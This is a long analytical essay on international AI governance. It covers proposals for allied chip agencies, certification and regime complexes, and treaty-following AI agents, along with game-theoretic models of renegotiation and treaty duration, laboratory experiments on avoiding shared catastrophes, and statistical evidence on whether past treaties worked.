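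Including China is a bigger problem. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, and his chip agreement builds on export controls aimed at China. He would leave agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the allied project, when the project could share information about its training runs and perhaps accept inspections. By then its members would have spent years trying to extend their lead. China might welcome the reassurance, but it might equally have decided that its security depended on having its own project.

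The plan also assumes that frontier AI will continue to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for the plan. Algorithms are already improving fast enough to make this a concern. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, so control of the chip supply may be less useful by the time the members are ready to use it.

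### Certifying countries and rewarding them with trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking governments rather than checking companies directly. Under the plan, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an International AI Organisation would develop standards and certify the states that complied with them. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Firms would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, and cloud providers could refuse to serve unlicensed firms.

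If a country let its companies train large models without licences, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate. Certified countries would then restrict trade in its AI products until it enforced the standards again. The organisation could also tighten the standards over time, and states would have to follow to keep trading freely with certified countries. This gives states a stronger incentive than a framework convention does, because a state can usually decline a convention's protocol without losing anything. States may also find certification easier to accept than Belfield's agency, which would monitor companies and data centres itself.

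The Financial Action Task Force is an encouraging precedent from finance. The G7 set it up in 1989 as an informal body to assess countries' anti-money-laundering laws. Klein and Patrick (2024) explain in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that financial institutions tend to reduce their business with countries on the task force's blacklist. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards, so rules that began with a few countries came to apply far beyond them.

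AI differs from banking because the countries most in need of restraint also have the most valuable products. Cutting off a small country with careless regulators would do the members little harm. But if the United States lost its certificate, the members would have to restrict their own access to American AI, which many of their companies and public services might depend on, so they would be tempted to overlook an American failure to meet the standards. Certification is therefore better suited to stopping new countries from becoming havens for unsafe development than to restraining the leaders, unless the United States and China both support it and are willing to apply it to each other.

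### A patchwork of institutions

Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect AI to be governed by a regime complex rather than a single institution. A regime complex is a collection of overlapping bodies with different members and nobody in overall charge. Some bodies would assess the science and others would set standards, share AI's benefits or deal with security threats. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, scientific panels, development banks and smaller groups of countries.

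These proposals give practical reasons for expecting several separate bodies to govern AI. AI raises too many different problems for one organisation to handle, and some of them require every country to take part while others require only a few. Treaties are also slow to negotiate and ratify, so most early progress will come through voluntary agreements. Separate bodies could adapt quickly, since a small group could revise its own rules without waiting for everyone else.

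The same freedom could leave gaps between the rules, and it would let dissatisfied states look for a more lenient body or create one. Klein and Patrick suggest several ways to coordinate the separate rules and bodies. The UN General Assembly could agree on common principles. States could report their AI laws to a clearing house, much as World Trade Organization members report their subsidies, so that governments could see where their rules conflicted. A small club could also develop demanding standards and invite others to adopt them later.

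These proposals would all be harder to carry out if the United States and China led rival clubs. Countries such as Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa could copy the club method and promote different standards. Conditions on access to AI would then lose much of their effect, because a country that disliked Western conditions could turn to China. Klein and Patrick note that countries seeking peaceful nuclear technology during the Cold War had to accept strict conditions because they had no alternative supplier.

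For frontier AI, though, the patchwork would need to be coherent only in some countries. Belfield estimates that international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Compatible rules in the countries where those companies train their models would cover most of the danger, even if other countries regulated chatbots or facial recognition in conflicting ways. But the rules would have to stay compatible. If a new training method made an old threshold useless, each body would decide whether and when to respond, and none could make the others follow.

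### AI agents that obey treaties

The Institute for Law & AI, with which Villalobos and Maas are affiliated, has proposed treaty-following AI agents, which could be added to any of these arrangements. Such an agent would carry out its user's instructions unless that would breach a particular treaty. Governments would agree on the treaty and then use only agents built to obey it. If this worked, a minister who wanted to cheat would need to find people or other AI systems that would do the work.

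A treaty's meaning can change while its words stay the same. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of the parties' later agreements and practice. For example, a treaty might ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP without specifying whether several smaller runs whose results are combined count as a single run. An official might then ask an AI agent to organise twenty such runs. If the parties later agree that these count as one run, someone must update every agent that learned the old interpretation.

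Nobody has settled who should interpret the treaty for the AI agents meant to follow it. If each government instructed its own agents, it could choose whatever interpretation suited it, and the agents would add little to an ordinary promise. A shared tribunal would be more impartial, but states would have to let it change the behaviour of systems they might use in their own ministries and armed forces. Letting the agents decide for themselves would give the companies that train them a large influence over what the treaty meant. More basically, developers must have the technical means to make agents obey reliably, and other governments must be able to check that they have done so.

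### Whether a weak start delays stronger rules

The main objection to starting small is that governments might stop there. Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework convention could create the illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. They cite research that partly attributes the delay in cutting emissions to the climate convention's lack of concrete duties. This could be especially bad for AI if a serious accident suddenly made the public demand action. Governments could satisfy that demand by signing a treaty with vague duties, and the pressure might fade before they had to negotiate strict ones.

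Supporters of a gradual approach can reply that strict duties depend on institutions and trust that do not exist yet. Belfield points out that the nuclear agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding. The American and British AI institutes have likewise started by testing models together. Without some experience of joint testing, governments seem unlikely to halt a valuable project because of another country's tests.

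The objection also assumes that a stronger agreement was available. Nele Matz-Lück, a legal scholar whom Villalobos and Maas cite, sees the need for a framework convention as a sign that negotiations have reached a stalemate. If so, the weak treaty has not displaced a strong one, although the same stalemate will make the protocols hard to negotiate. The objection is most persuasive when governments are briefly willing to do more than usual, as they might be after a disaster.

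The case for building institutions first is much stronger for some first steps than for others. A chip register helps future inspectors know where to look, and joint testing gives institutes a common record of what their methods can detect. A declaration of principles does neither. But even useful institutions could come too late if agreeing on inspections again took thirteen years.

Villalobos and Maas suggest deadlines for negotiating protocols, which would help with this. Deadlines would help more if missing one had a consequence, such as a temporary cap on training that took effect automatically. But governments would then have to accept the possibility of a cap when they signed the first agreement, and many would prefer to start small because they are unwilling to do that.

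## What theory says about starting small and revising later

Governments that would reject a permanent limit on AI training might accept one they expected to renegotiate in a few years. Political scientists and economists have worked out when agreeing to renegotiate later makes sense, mostly with simple mathematical models of treaties on arms, trade and the climate. Nobody designed these models for AI, and they leave out most of domestic politics. They are useful mainly for showing how a feature that makes an agreement easier to sign can make it harder to keep or extend.

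### Limited terms and planned renegotiation

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) considers states that expect to gain from cooperating but won't know who gains most until they have lived under the agreement. They can refuse to sign, sign an agreement with no end date, or sign for a limited term and renegotiate when they know more. Renegotiating lets them correct terms that have turned out badly for someone, but it takes time and money and might fail. States should therefore plan to renegotiate when the expected gain from rebalancing the terms outweighs these drawbacks. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) adds that states use limited terms more when they face more uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less when such terms cost more.

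In her earlier model, noise is also a reason not to renegotiate. She uses the term for changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. If cyberattacks by AI agents halved in the first two years of a training cap, the cap might have worked, or companies might have improved their security. Parties that cannot tell the difference learn little from a review, so they have less reason to hold one. Parties to an AI agreement would learn more from reviews if they collected evidence from the first day, such as test results for models trained with different amounts of computation.

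Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, illustrates the argument with the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota that also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers whose output was growing fast wanted room to expand. Koremenos thinks this dispute would have been intractable without a limited term. Because the term was limited, every state had a reason to keep to the quotas until they were renegotiated. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

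In AI, the United States is roughly in Brazil's position and China in that of the African producers. A permanent agreement that froze their present shares of computing power would suit the United States and give China a reason to refuse. But a coffee quota that is wrong for a few years only costs money, while letting a safety limit lapse too early might do permanent harm. The coffee case is therefore a stronger argument for renegotiating each country's share than for letting the limit itself expire.

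States negotiating the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons had a similar argument. *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts that Italy's delegate warned that a permanent treaty would put future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with states free to leave on six months' notice. The parties instead chose a twenty-five-year term followed by a conference on extension, and in 1995 they made the treaty permanent. Automatic renewal would be useful for AI because a government that wanted to end the limits would have to leave openly, whereas under Finke's five-year term it could refuse an extension.

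### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a limit on AI training is worth 10 a year to a state for two years. For the next two years, it is worth either 20 or minus 15 a year, with equal chance. The limit might become more valuable because AI proved more dangerous than expected, or harmful because safety research had removed the danger and the state was still giving up the benefits.

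If the rule is fixed, the state expects 20 + ½(40) + ½(−30) = 25. Adding a review after the second year takes 2 off the state's payoff in either case, but in the bad case it loosens the limit enough to make it worth 5 a year, so the state expects 43. If the state instead has a right to leave in the bad case and get nothing from then on, it expects 40.

| Rule | Years 1–2 | Years 3–4, good case | Years 3–4, bad case | Cost of review | Expected total |
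|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20 | 40 | −30 | 0 | 25 |
| Right to leave | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Review | 20 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 43 |

For this state, a right to leave is almost as good as a review. But its departure might end the agreement for everyone else, including states for which the limit has become worth 20 a year. If the review reduced the state's payoff by more than 5, the state would expect more from a right to leave. A slow review that every legislature had to ratify could therefore lose a member that a quick one would have kept.

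The example assumes that the review improves the rule, but some reviews only move gains from one party to another. Suppose one of two states will gain 20 a year in the later period and the other will lose 15 a year, but neither knows in advance which it will be. If both could commit never to leave, each would expect 25, as before. If the loser leaves and the agreement collapses, each expects 20. A review that splits their joint gain of 5 a year evenly gives each of them 20 + 5 − 2 = 23. Renegotiation is better than collapse but worse, on average, than a commitment that both would keep. States that dislike risk might still prefer renegotiation, because the fixed rule gives each of them an even chance of losing 30 in the later period.

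### Bargaining over a longer future

How long an agreement will last also affects how hard states bargain before they sign it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, then repeatedly choose whether to keep it.

In the second phase, a cheating state gains until the others notice, and then loses the benefits of cooperation for good. States that care more about the future have more to lose by cheating. Quick detection also discourages cheating, because it shortens the time in which a state can gain from it. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce, since the state with the worse terms gives up less by breaking them.

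Caring about the future has the opposite effect in the first phase. Fearon imagines two states that would accept either of two deals but disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If neither gives in immediately, the average wait is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* is what the first state gets each year from its preferred deal and *y* is what it gets from the other one, out of a total gain of 1. Each year without a deal, the two states lose *c*₁ and *c*₂, and both discount the future at rate *r*. In Fearon's numerical example, *x* − *y* is 1, each state loses 5 a year and *r* is 10%, so the average wait is one year. If *r* were 2%, it would be five years. States that value the future more gain more by holding out for their preferred deal, and they lose less by waiting because a deal next year is almost as good to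 them as a deal today.

The model also has outcomes in which one side gives in at once, and it allows only two deals. When states can propose any compromise, agreement comes immediately in some models and after a long delay in others.

Fearon's argument favours a temporary first agreement. If the gains from cooperating will last only a short time, states have less to win by holding out, and he finds that they settle sooner on average. The United States and China might each accept an inconvenient way of counting computation if it applied for three years, but not if it applied for thirty. If both expected the first agreement's definitions to carry over into the second, though, they would bargain over them as hard as if they were permanent.

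A fixed end date can also tempt states to cheat. Near the end, a state has little future cooperation left to lose, and other states that foresee this may cheat even earlier. Fearon gives this problem little weight because it can disappear in models where states are unsure when cooperation will end. A treaty that names its expiry date removes that uncertainty, so the parties would need a realistic prospect of renewal to discourage cheating in the final year.

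The second agreement will probably be harder to negotiate if the parties mean it to last. The first one could help by setting precedents and by making failure more politically damaging, as happened in world trade talks, where deadlocks brought warnings that the whole trade system might collapse. In talks among many countries, a state that holds out also risks being left out of a deal among the others. France and Germany used this threat against Britain when they were negotiating the Single European Act. The threat would have little force against the United States or China, since each would gain little from an AI agreement that left out the other.

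### What applies while the parties renegotiate

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, shows how the prospect of renegotiation can distort what countries do beforehand. In his climate models, a country that has invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit. Countries that foresee this invest less. This underinvestment can be so severe that a series of short agreements leaves everyone worse off than no agreement. The best commitment is therefore longer when underinvestment is a serious problem, and shorter when the parties are very unsure what limits they will need.

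An AI agreement could have a similar problem. If a government helped its companies manage with less computation, other governments might argue that it could accept a lower cap. A government that expected this would have a reason to keep building data centres instead.

Harstad's solution is to keep the old limits in force while the parties negotiate new ones. A country that can easily meet those limits loses little by waiting, so preparing for them strengthens its bargaining position. On this reasoning, a cap on AI training should stay in force until the parties replace it, as in the MIRI draft. But a government that prefers the old cap would also lose little by waiting.

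A right to leave would put some pressure on that government. *Contracting on Time* (2005), a model of trade between two parties, shows that a contract with no end date, which either side may end with advance notice, can protect investment as well as a series of fixed-term contracts that are constantly renegotiated. The MIRI draft is similar, with no end date and a twelve-month notice period. But leaving an AI agreement could do more harm than leaving a trade contract, because it could put everyone in danger rather than mostly reducing the other side's profits.

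### Good compliance with easy duties

A small first agreement may well have an excellent compliance record. Some scholars in the 1990s noted that states generally obeyed regulatory treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that cooperation could grow if governments managed problems instead of punishing violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states often comply because a treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would otherwise have done.

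For example, an AI agreement might require developers to notify their governments of large training runs, which the biggest developers might be willing to do anyway. Every state could comply for five years without showing whether it would obey a cap that stopped a valuable run. As requirements become stricter, states have more to gain from cheating, so the parties need stronger checks and penalties. They could test those checks in the early years, while compliance is easy. A government might hide a training run as an exercise to see how long inspectors take to find it.

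Weak verification may also explain why a first agreement is vague. Fearon expects states to avoid serious bargaining, and perhaps to sign a vague framework agreement, when they doubt they can enforce a deal. If governments prefer a loose framework convention on AI for this reason, better ways of detecting hidden training would help the second agreement more than further drafting would. A temporary agreement can still involve a strong commitment. Koremenos argues that the temporary coffee agreements required a bigger change in behaviour than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did.

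### Admitting members in sequence

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that an organisation can achieve deeper cooperation by starting with a few states and adding others later. They support this with evidence from the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The advantage depends partly on the voting rules.

Suppose five states want 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 inspections a year. If all five write the rules by majority vote, they settle on 6, the middle preference. If the three strictest start alone, they settle on 8 and then admit the others one at a time on those terms. When the fourth joins, only two of the four members want fewer than 8, so nothing changes. Once the fifth joins, three of the five want fewer, and a simple majority can lower the number to 6. If a change needs four votes, the number stays at 8.

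The voting rule that protects the founders' choice also gives other states a reason not to join. A state that had no part in writing the rules, and has little chance of changing them, may refuse to join unless it needs something from the members. Access to chips might persuade a country without its own AI industry, but it would be less likely to persuade China, especially as China makes more of its own chips. Including China from the beginning would avoid this problem, although the first rules might be weaker.

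Adding members can also make an agreement less effective. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* found that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, were most effective when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, their effect declined until it was no longer statistically significant. This trade-off may be weaker where members can accept different levels of obligation, but that is hard to arrange for a cap on AI training.

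Outsiders may also hope to benefit from other countries' restraint without joining. In a standard climate model that Harstad describes, at most three countries cooperate. A country that leaves saves the whole cost of its own emissions cuts, while each remaining member relaxes its cuts only slightly. With *m* members, the saving grows in proportion to (*m* − 1)² and the loss from the others' weaker cuts grows in proportion to *m* − 1, so a country gains by leaving when there are more than three members.

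More countries may cooperate if members can respond to a country that stays out by signing only a short agreement until it joins. Short climate agreements discourage investment in clean energy, which also hurts the outsider and makes staying out less attractive. Denying chips to outsiders, as MIRI and Belfield propose, would pressure them more directly, but a state with another supplier would still be safer because of the members' restraint.

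### When a partial agreement blocks a fuller one

Trade economists have long argued about whether regional trade agreements are building blocks or stumbling blocks for global free trade. An agreement can expand if firms outside it lose sales and press their governments to join, but firms inside it may come to depend on their privileged access and oppose letting competitors in.

If an AI agreement reserved advanced chips for its members, outsiders would want to join, but companies that no longer faced foreign rivals might lobby against admitting those rivals' countries. An agreement on joint safety testing would give members much less of a commercial advantage, so they would have less reason to keep others out.

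A partial agreement can also block a fuller one by being good enough. For example, a government might value a partial agreement at 8 and a full one at 10, and put the burden of negotiating the full one at 3. With no agreement in place, it would gain 7 by negotiating the full one. Once it has the partial agreement, the full one would add only 2, which is less than the burden of 3, so it stops. The partial agreement therefore does harm if this government's consent is essential and the full agreement was otherwise achievable.

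Negotiators could reduce this risk by saving some of the most valuable exchanges for the second stage. If the United States cared most about inspections and China about access to chips, a later agreement that provided both would give each a reason to return. But the first agreement would then be worth less to both governments, and either might decide not to sign it.

### Leaving revisions to a technical body

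Governments can avoid some renegotiation by letting a technical body revise certain rules itself, such as the method for counting computation. In the invented example above, a review might then cost 2 instead of more than 5. This would also stop a government from blocking a minor change by holding out.

Governments would still bargain over who sat on the body and what it could decide. Fearon's argument suggests they would bargain harder if the body's powers were permanent, so they might find it easier to delegate a few narrow questions for a trial period.

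Another risk is capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the interests it should restrain. Many of the people who best understand frontier training work for the companies that do it, and the body would need those companies' data. A powerful government could also capture the body by supplying most of its staff and money. Publishing the evidence for each decision would help outsiders detect bias, but some of that evidence would be commercially sensitive or useful to attackers.

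Delegation can also bind states to rules they never accepted. A government might agree to inspections of training runs above 10^25 FLOP, only for a committee to lower the threshold to 10^23 three years later and bring the country's universities under inspection. If its legislature objected, the government might ignore the new rule or leave the agreement. Negotiators could let the committee move the threshold by no more than a factor of ten and give governments sixty days to object. These limits would protect consent but could delay the response to a sudden breakthrough in training methods.

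Governments can most safely delegate a task to a technical body when they agree on the aim and lack only technical knowledge. Counting computation is close to that case. Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release also requires a judgement about how much risk to accept, so a technical body that made this decision would be making a political choice.

### Signs of growth, stagnation and exit

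An agreement is more likely to grow if inspectors can find a violation before the violator has gained much from it, if outsiders are seeking to join, and if the parties have already changed at least one rule in response to evidence. Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that states tend to renegotiate when they learn more about a treaty's consequences. A review conference with no new evidence to discuss will therefore probably leave the rules as they are.

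A stagnant agreement could seem to work well for years, because every party would comply with duties that matched what its companies already did. Governments would attend each review but postpone the difficult decisions, and companies that benefited from keeping competitors out would argue against admitting new members. The clearest warning sign would be a state that could veto changes and would lose nothing if talks failed.

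A government is likely to leave an agreement when it expects to gain more by leaving than by waiting for the next review. If it can leave in four months and a review takes two years, it may well leave before the review is finished. A change of government can also end a commitment. Buisseret and Bernhardt model this problem in *Re-election and Renegotiation* and give the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as examples.

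An agreement can also end without anyone leaving it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals ended this way on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). For an AI agreement with a fixed term, one sign that it might end the same way would be the preparations to scale up that Finke warns about. If governments allowed these preparations and had not yet begun talks on renewal, they would probably be expecting the limits to expire.

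## Laboratory experiments and statistics on past treaties

Models of treaty design assume that governments identify their interests and act on them. Economists have tested parts of this in games where people play with real money and try to avoid a shared danger, changing one feature of the game at a time. Political scientists have compared the records of real treaties. The experiments are better at isolating causes, but only the statistics cover actual governments.

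### Games about avoiding a shared catastrophe

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to keep or spend on up to twenty poker chips for a common pool. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each group member 5 cents, but if the pool fell short of a danger point, every member lost about €15. Students also had €20 that could cover this loss but could not buy chips.

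Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Some groups knew that the danger point was 150 chips, while for others a computerised wheel set it between 100 and 200 after the students had contributed. The size of the loss was also either known or uncertain, and when uncertain it could be anywhere from €10 to €20. Ten groups played under each condition.

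| Condition | Average target proposed | Average chips contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger point and loss both known | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the danger point uncertain | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The students' incentives explain most of this. Suppose the danger point is 150 and each of the other nine students gives 15 chips. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15, so the chip is worth giving. When the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. An expensive chip still costs €1, but it is worth only 20 cents to the student who gives it, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the pool. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, so everyone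 would like the group to give 200 chips, even though each student does better by holding back expensive chips and letting the others pay.

Students were also much less likely to keep their pledges when the danger point was uncertain. When they knew it, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, one student caused the failure by giving far less. When only the danger point was uncertain, students proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but 82% of them gave less than they had pledged.

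Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty a group could tolerate. If the danger point lies in a range *w* chips wide, an expensive chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*w*. With a loss *X*, a chip price *c* and a return *b* to the contributor, giving the chip pays for itself when

*w* ≤ *X* / (*c* − *b*)

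Here that is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. The model therefore predicts that groups can cooperate when the range is 10 chips wide but not when it is 20. Another experiment tested this prediction with ten groups of ten per condition.

| Danger point | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
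| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges are the same as in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those groups and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

For AI, the danger point would be the amount of computation, or the level of ability, at which a system could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where it is, and proposed thresholds vary widely. Better science might narrow the range without changing how governments behave. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group from catastrophe.

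Writing a number into a treaty doesn't solve this problem. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would tell governments what they had agreed to, but a state could exceed it without harm if the danger began only at 10^26. The students cooperated because they knew that falling short would cost them money, and a legal limit has that effect only if breaking it also has consequences.

The games also leave out disagreement about whether the danger exists, which matters a great deal for AI. Every student knew that a danger point existed, and even the uncertain loss was never below €10. Some governments doubt that advanced AI poses a catastrophic danger at all, so the finding that uncertainty about the loss did no harm may not apply to them. Uncertain warnings still seem better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain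 threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold, though often not enough to stay safe.

### Review raised pledges more than contributions

Many proposals for AI rely on governments announcing what they will do and then examining each other's progress. Prompted by the Paris Agreement on climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested a simple version of this in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. They put 195 students in groups of five and gave each student 20 chips, 15 of which were expensive to contribute. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member was sure to lose €20. Above 50 chips, the chance of the loss fell steadily, reaching zero if the group contributed all 100.

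The students chose a group target, made individual pledges and contributed in two rounds. In three of the four conditions they also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades. The grades did not affect anyone's payment. Some groups graded after the pledges, some between the two rounds and some at the end.

Review made the students set higher targets and pledge more, but it raised contributions much less. Individual proposals for the group target were about 13 chips higher when the grading came straight after the pledges or at the end, and higher targets went with higher pledges. Grading before or midway through the contributions had no statistically significant effect on them. Groups graded at the end contributed 19% more than groups without review, which cut the average chance of disaster from 84% to 62%, but the difference was on the edge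 of statistical significance. Barrett and Dannenberg found no direct effect of review on contributions, only an indirect one through higher pledges and higher expectations of other people.

Students who graded each other right after pledging gave better grades for larger pledges, because they had nothing else to judge. Those who graded midway ignored the pledges and looked at contributions. In grading at the end, students who had pledged a lot tended to get worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount. A review conference for AI would probably be more useful if it examined inspection records and test results instead of comparing national plans.

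The groups that did well gave more from the start. In the eleven groups that gave at least 75 chips, members contributed an average of 12.6 chips each in the first stage, compared with 5.8 in the six groups that gave 50 or fewer. One or two members who gave almost nothing at first usually ruined the outcome, partly because the others then cut their contributions. This supports asking the United States and China to make a visible concession early in an agreement, such as opening a large data centre to inspectors. It doesn't prove that such a step would work, because nobody assigned groups to start generously, and those that did may have had more cooperative members.

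The students could only express approval or disapproval, unlike states in the renegotiations that Koremenos studied. The results are therefore evidence against relying on peer pressure, but they provide little evidence about renegotiation.

### What students can show about governments

A student's decision with €15 at stake is very different from a government's decision to halt a national AI programme. The students were anonymous and equally rich, and they played the real game only once. Governments know each other, differ enormously in power and meet repeatedly, which could help them build trust. Governments also answer to companies, armed forces and voters, who may want different things.

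The games also gave every player perfect information about contributions, whereas a government could hide a training run or dispute how much computation it had used. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) make a similar point about climate pledges, which countries express in terms that are hard to compare. They add that cooperation tends to get harder as groups grow, so a game with five players may overstate how well a review process would work among nearly two hundred states.

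The researchers assigned students to conditions at random, so a large difference between conditions is good evidence that the rules of the game caused it. The success rates themselves, however, do not transfer to treaties. Eight groups in ten avoided disaster when they knew the danger point, but that does not mean an AI treaty with a clear limit has an 80% chance of success.

The samples are also small, because each group produces only one outcome. The 400 students in the 2012 experiment produced forty outcomes, ten per condition. That was enough to detect a fall from ten successes to none, but samples of this size are too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. The pledge-and-review experiment therefore does not establish whether review at the end helps.

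### What past treaties have achieved

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two parties and pooled the results of 82 of the better ones. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, the team put the results on a common scale by dividing each estimated effect by its statistical uncertainty. A high score can reflect a large effect or just a lot of data, so it is a poor guide to how much good a treaty did.

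Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that researchers have not studied many of these treaties rigorously enough to detect a benefit, so the finding is weaker than the title implies. Individual treaties can also succeed even when the average effect is not measurable, and Barrett and Dannenberg consider the agreement protecting the ozone layer a success.

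The team then looked at four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were more successful. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules had no such association with success. Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to achieve less, perhaps because negotiators weakened the terms until everyone could accept them. This finding gives some support to starting an AI agreement with a few members.

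Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found the largest effects when they measured change from the date of signing. They found much smaller effects when measuring from ratification, and none when measuring from entry into force. He attributes this to governments influencing each other during negotiations, but another possible explanation is that governments sign treaties when they are already changing course. If Hoffman is right, AI negotiations could be valuable before any treaty took effect, but their influence might fade unless the treaty had penalties.

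### Why a successful treaty may owe little to its design

States choose which treaties to join, and those that join are often the ones that would have done what the treaty requires anyway. This selection effect can make a useless treaty appear effective. Researchers try to correct for it by comparing countries with similar wealth, political systems and other measurable traits, but they cannot measure everything that makes a government willing both to join and to comply.

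*Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) shows how easily a statistical analysis can find effects that a treaty probably did not have. It repeated 94 analyses from 16 published studies on subjects with little connection to trade, such as literacy and torture, and added a variable to each for whether a country belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor. Membership should have been irrelevant, like a placebo in a drug trial. By chance, it would have appeared statistically significant in about a tenth of the analyses, but it did so in about a third, seeming to reduce torture and lengthen lives.

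They repeated the exercise with a convention that regulates trade in endangered plants and animals. Membership appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1% and the probability of political instability by 43%. The usual statistical corrections did not reduce the rate of false findings and sometimes increased it.

This casts doubt on the pooled study's finding, reported by Poirier and Hoffman, that the WTO's predecessor had some of the largest beneficial effects on social outcomes, including lower child labour. Chaudoin and colleagues excluded trade outcomes from their test, though, so their results do not undermine the evidence that trade treaties affect trade.

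*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply by Simmons and Hopkins to a critic of earlier research, argues that a treaty can attract the states most likely to comply and still make them comply more than they otherwise would have. An AI treaty that only cautious governments joined could therefore do some good, but its compliance record would overstate its effect.

Treaty clauses raise the same difficulty as membership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 treaties cover stable subjects and 50 cover volatile ones. Whatever clauses they contain, 90 per cent of the treaties on stable subjects and half of those on volatile subjects survive for twenty years. Negotiators worry more about volatile subjects, so they put a withdrawal clause in 40 of those treaties and in only 10 of the others.

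| | Treaties | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a withdrawal clause | 10 stable, 40 volatile | 9 + 20 = 29 | 58% |
| Without a withdrawal clause | 40 stable, 10 volatile | 36 + 5 = 41 | 82% |

In this example, withdrawal clauses appear to shorten the lives of treaties but have no effect. Other clauses can falsely appear to lengthen them. If governments on good terms were more willing to accept regular reviews, treaties with reviews would last longer even if nobody learned anything from the reviews. A negotiator therefore cannot tell from survival rates alone whether an AI agreement needs more or less flexibility.

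### How much notice states usually give

Statistics on clauses still show what governments have been willing to sign. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes withdrawal clauses as pervasive. To avoid studying only famous treaties, Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) analysed the notice periods in 86 agreements. Finke recommends four months' notice for AI, which he places at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

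Governments have accepted notice periods as short as Finke's, but his is fairly short. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains why longer notice might attract members. A withdrawal clause insures a state against changed circumstances, and a long notice period protects it from other members leaving suddenly to gain an advantage. For AI, these two benefits conflict more than usual, because a state that feared a breakthrough by an outsider would want to leave quickly itself but would want its rivals to give a year's warning.

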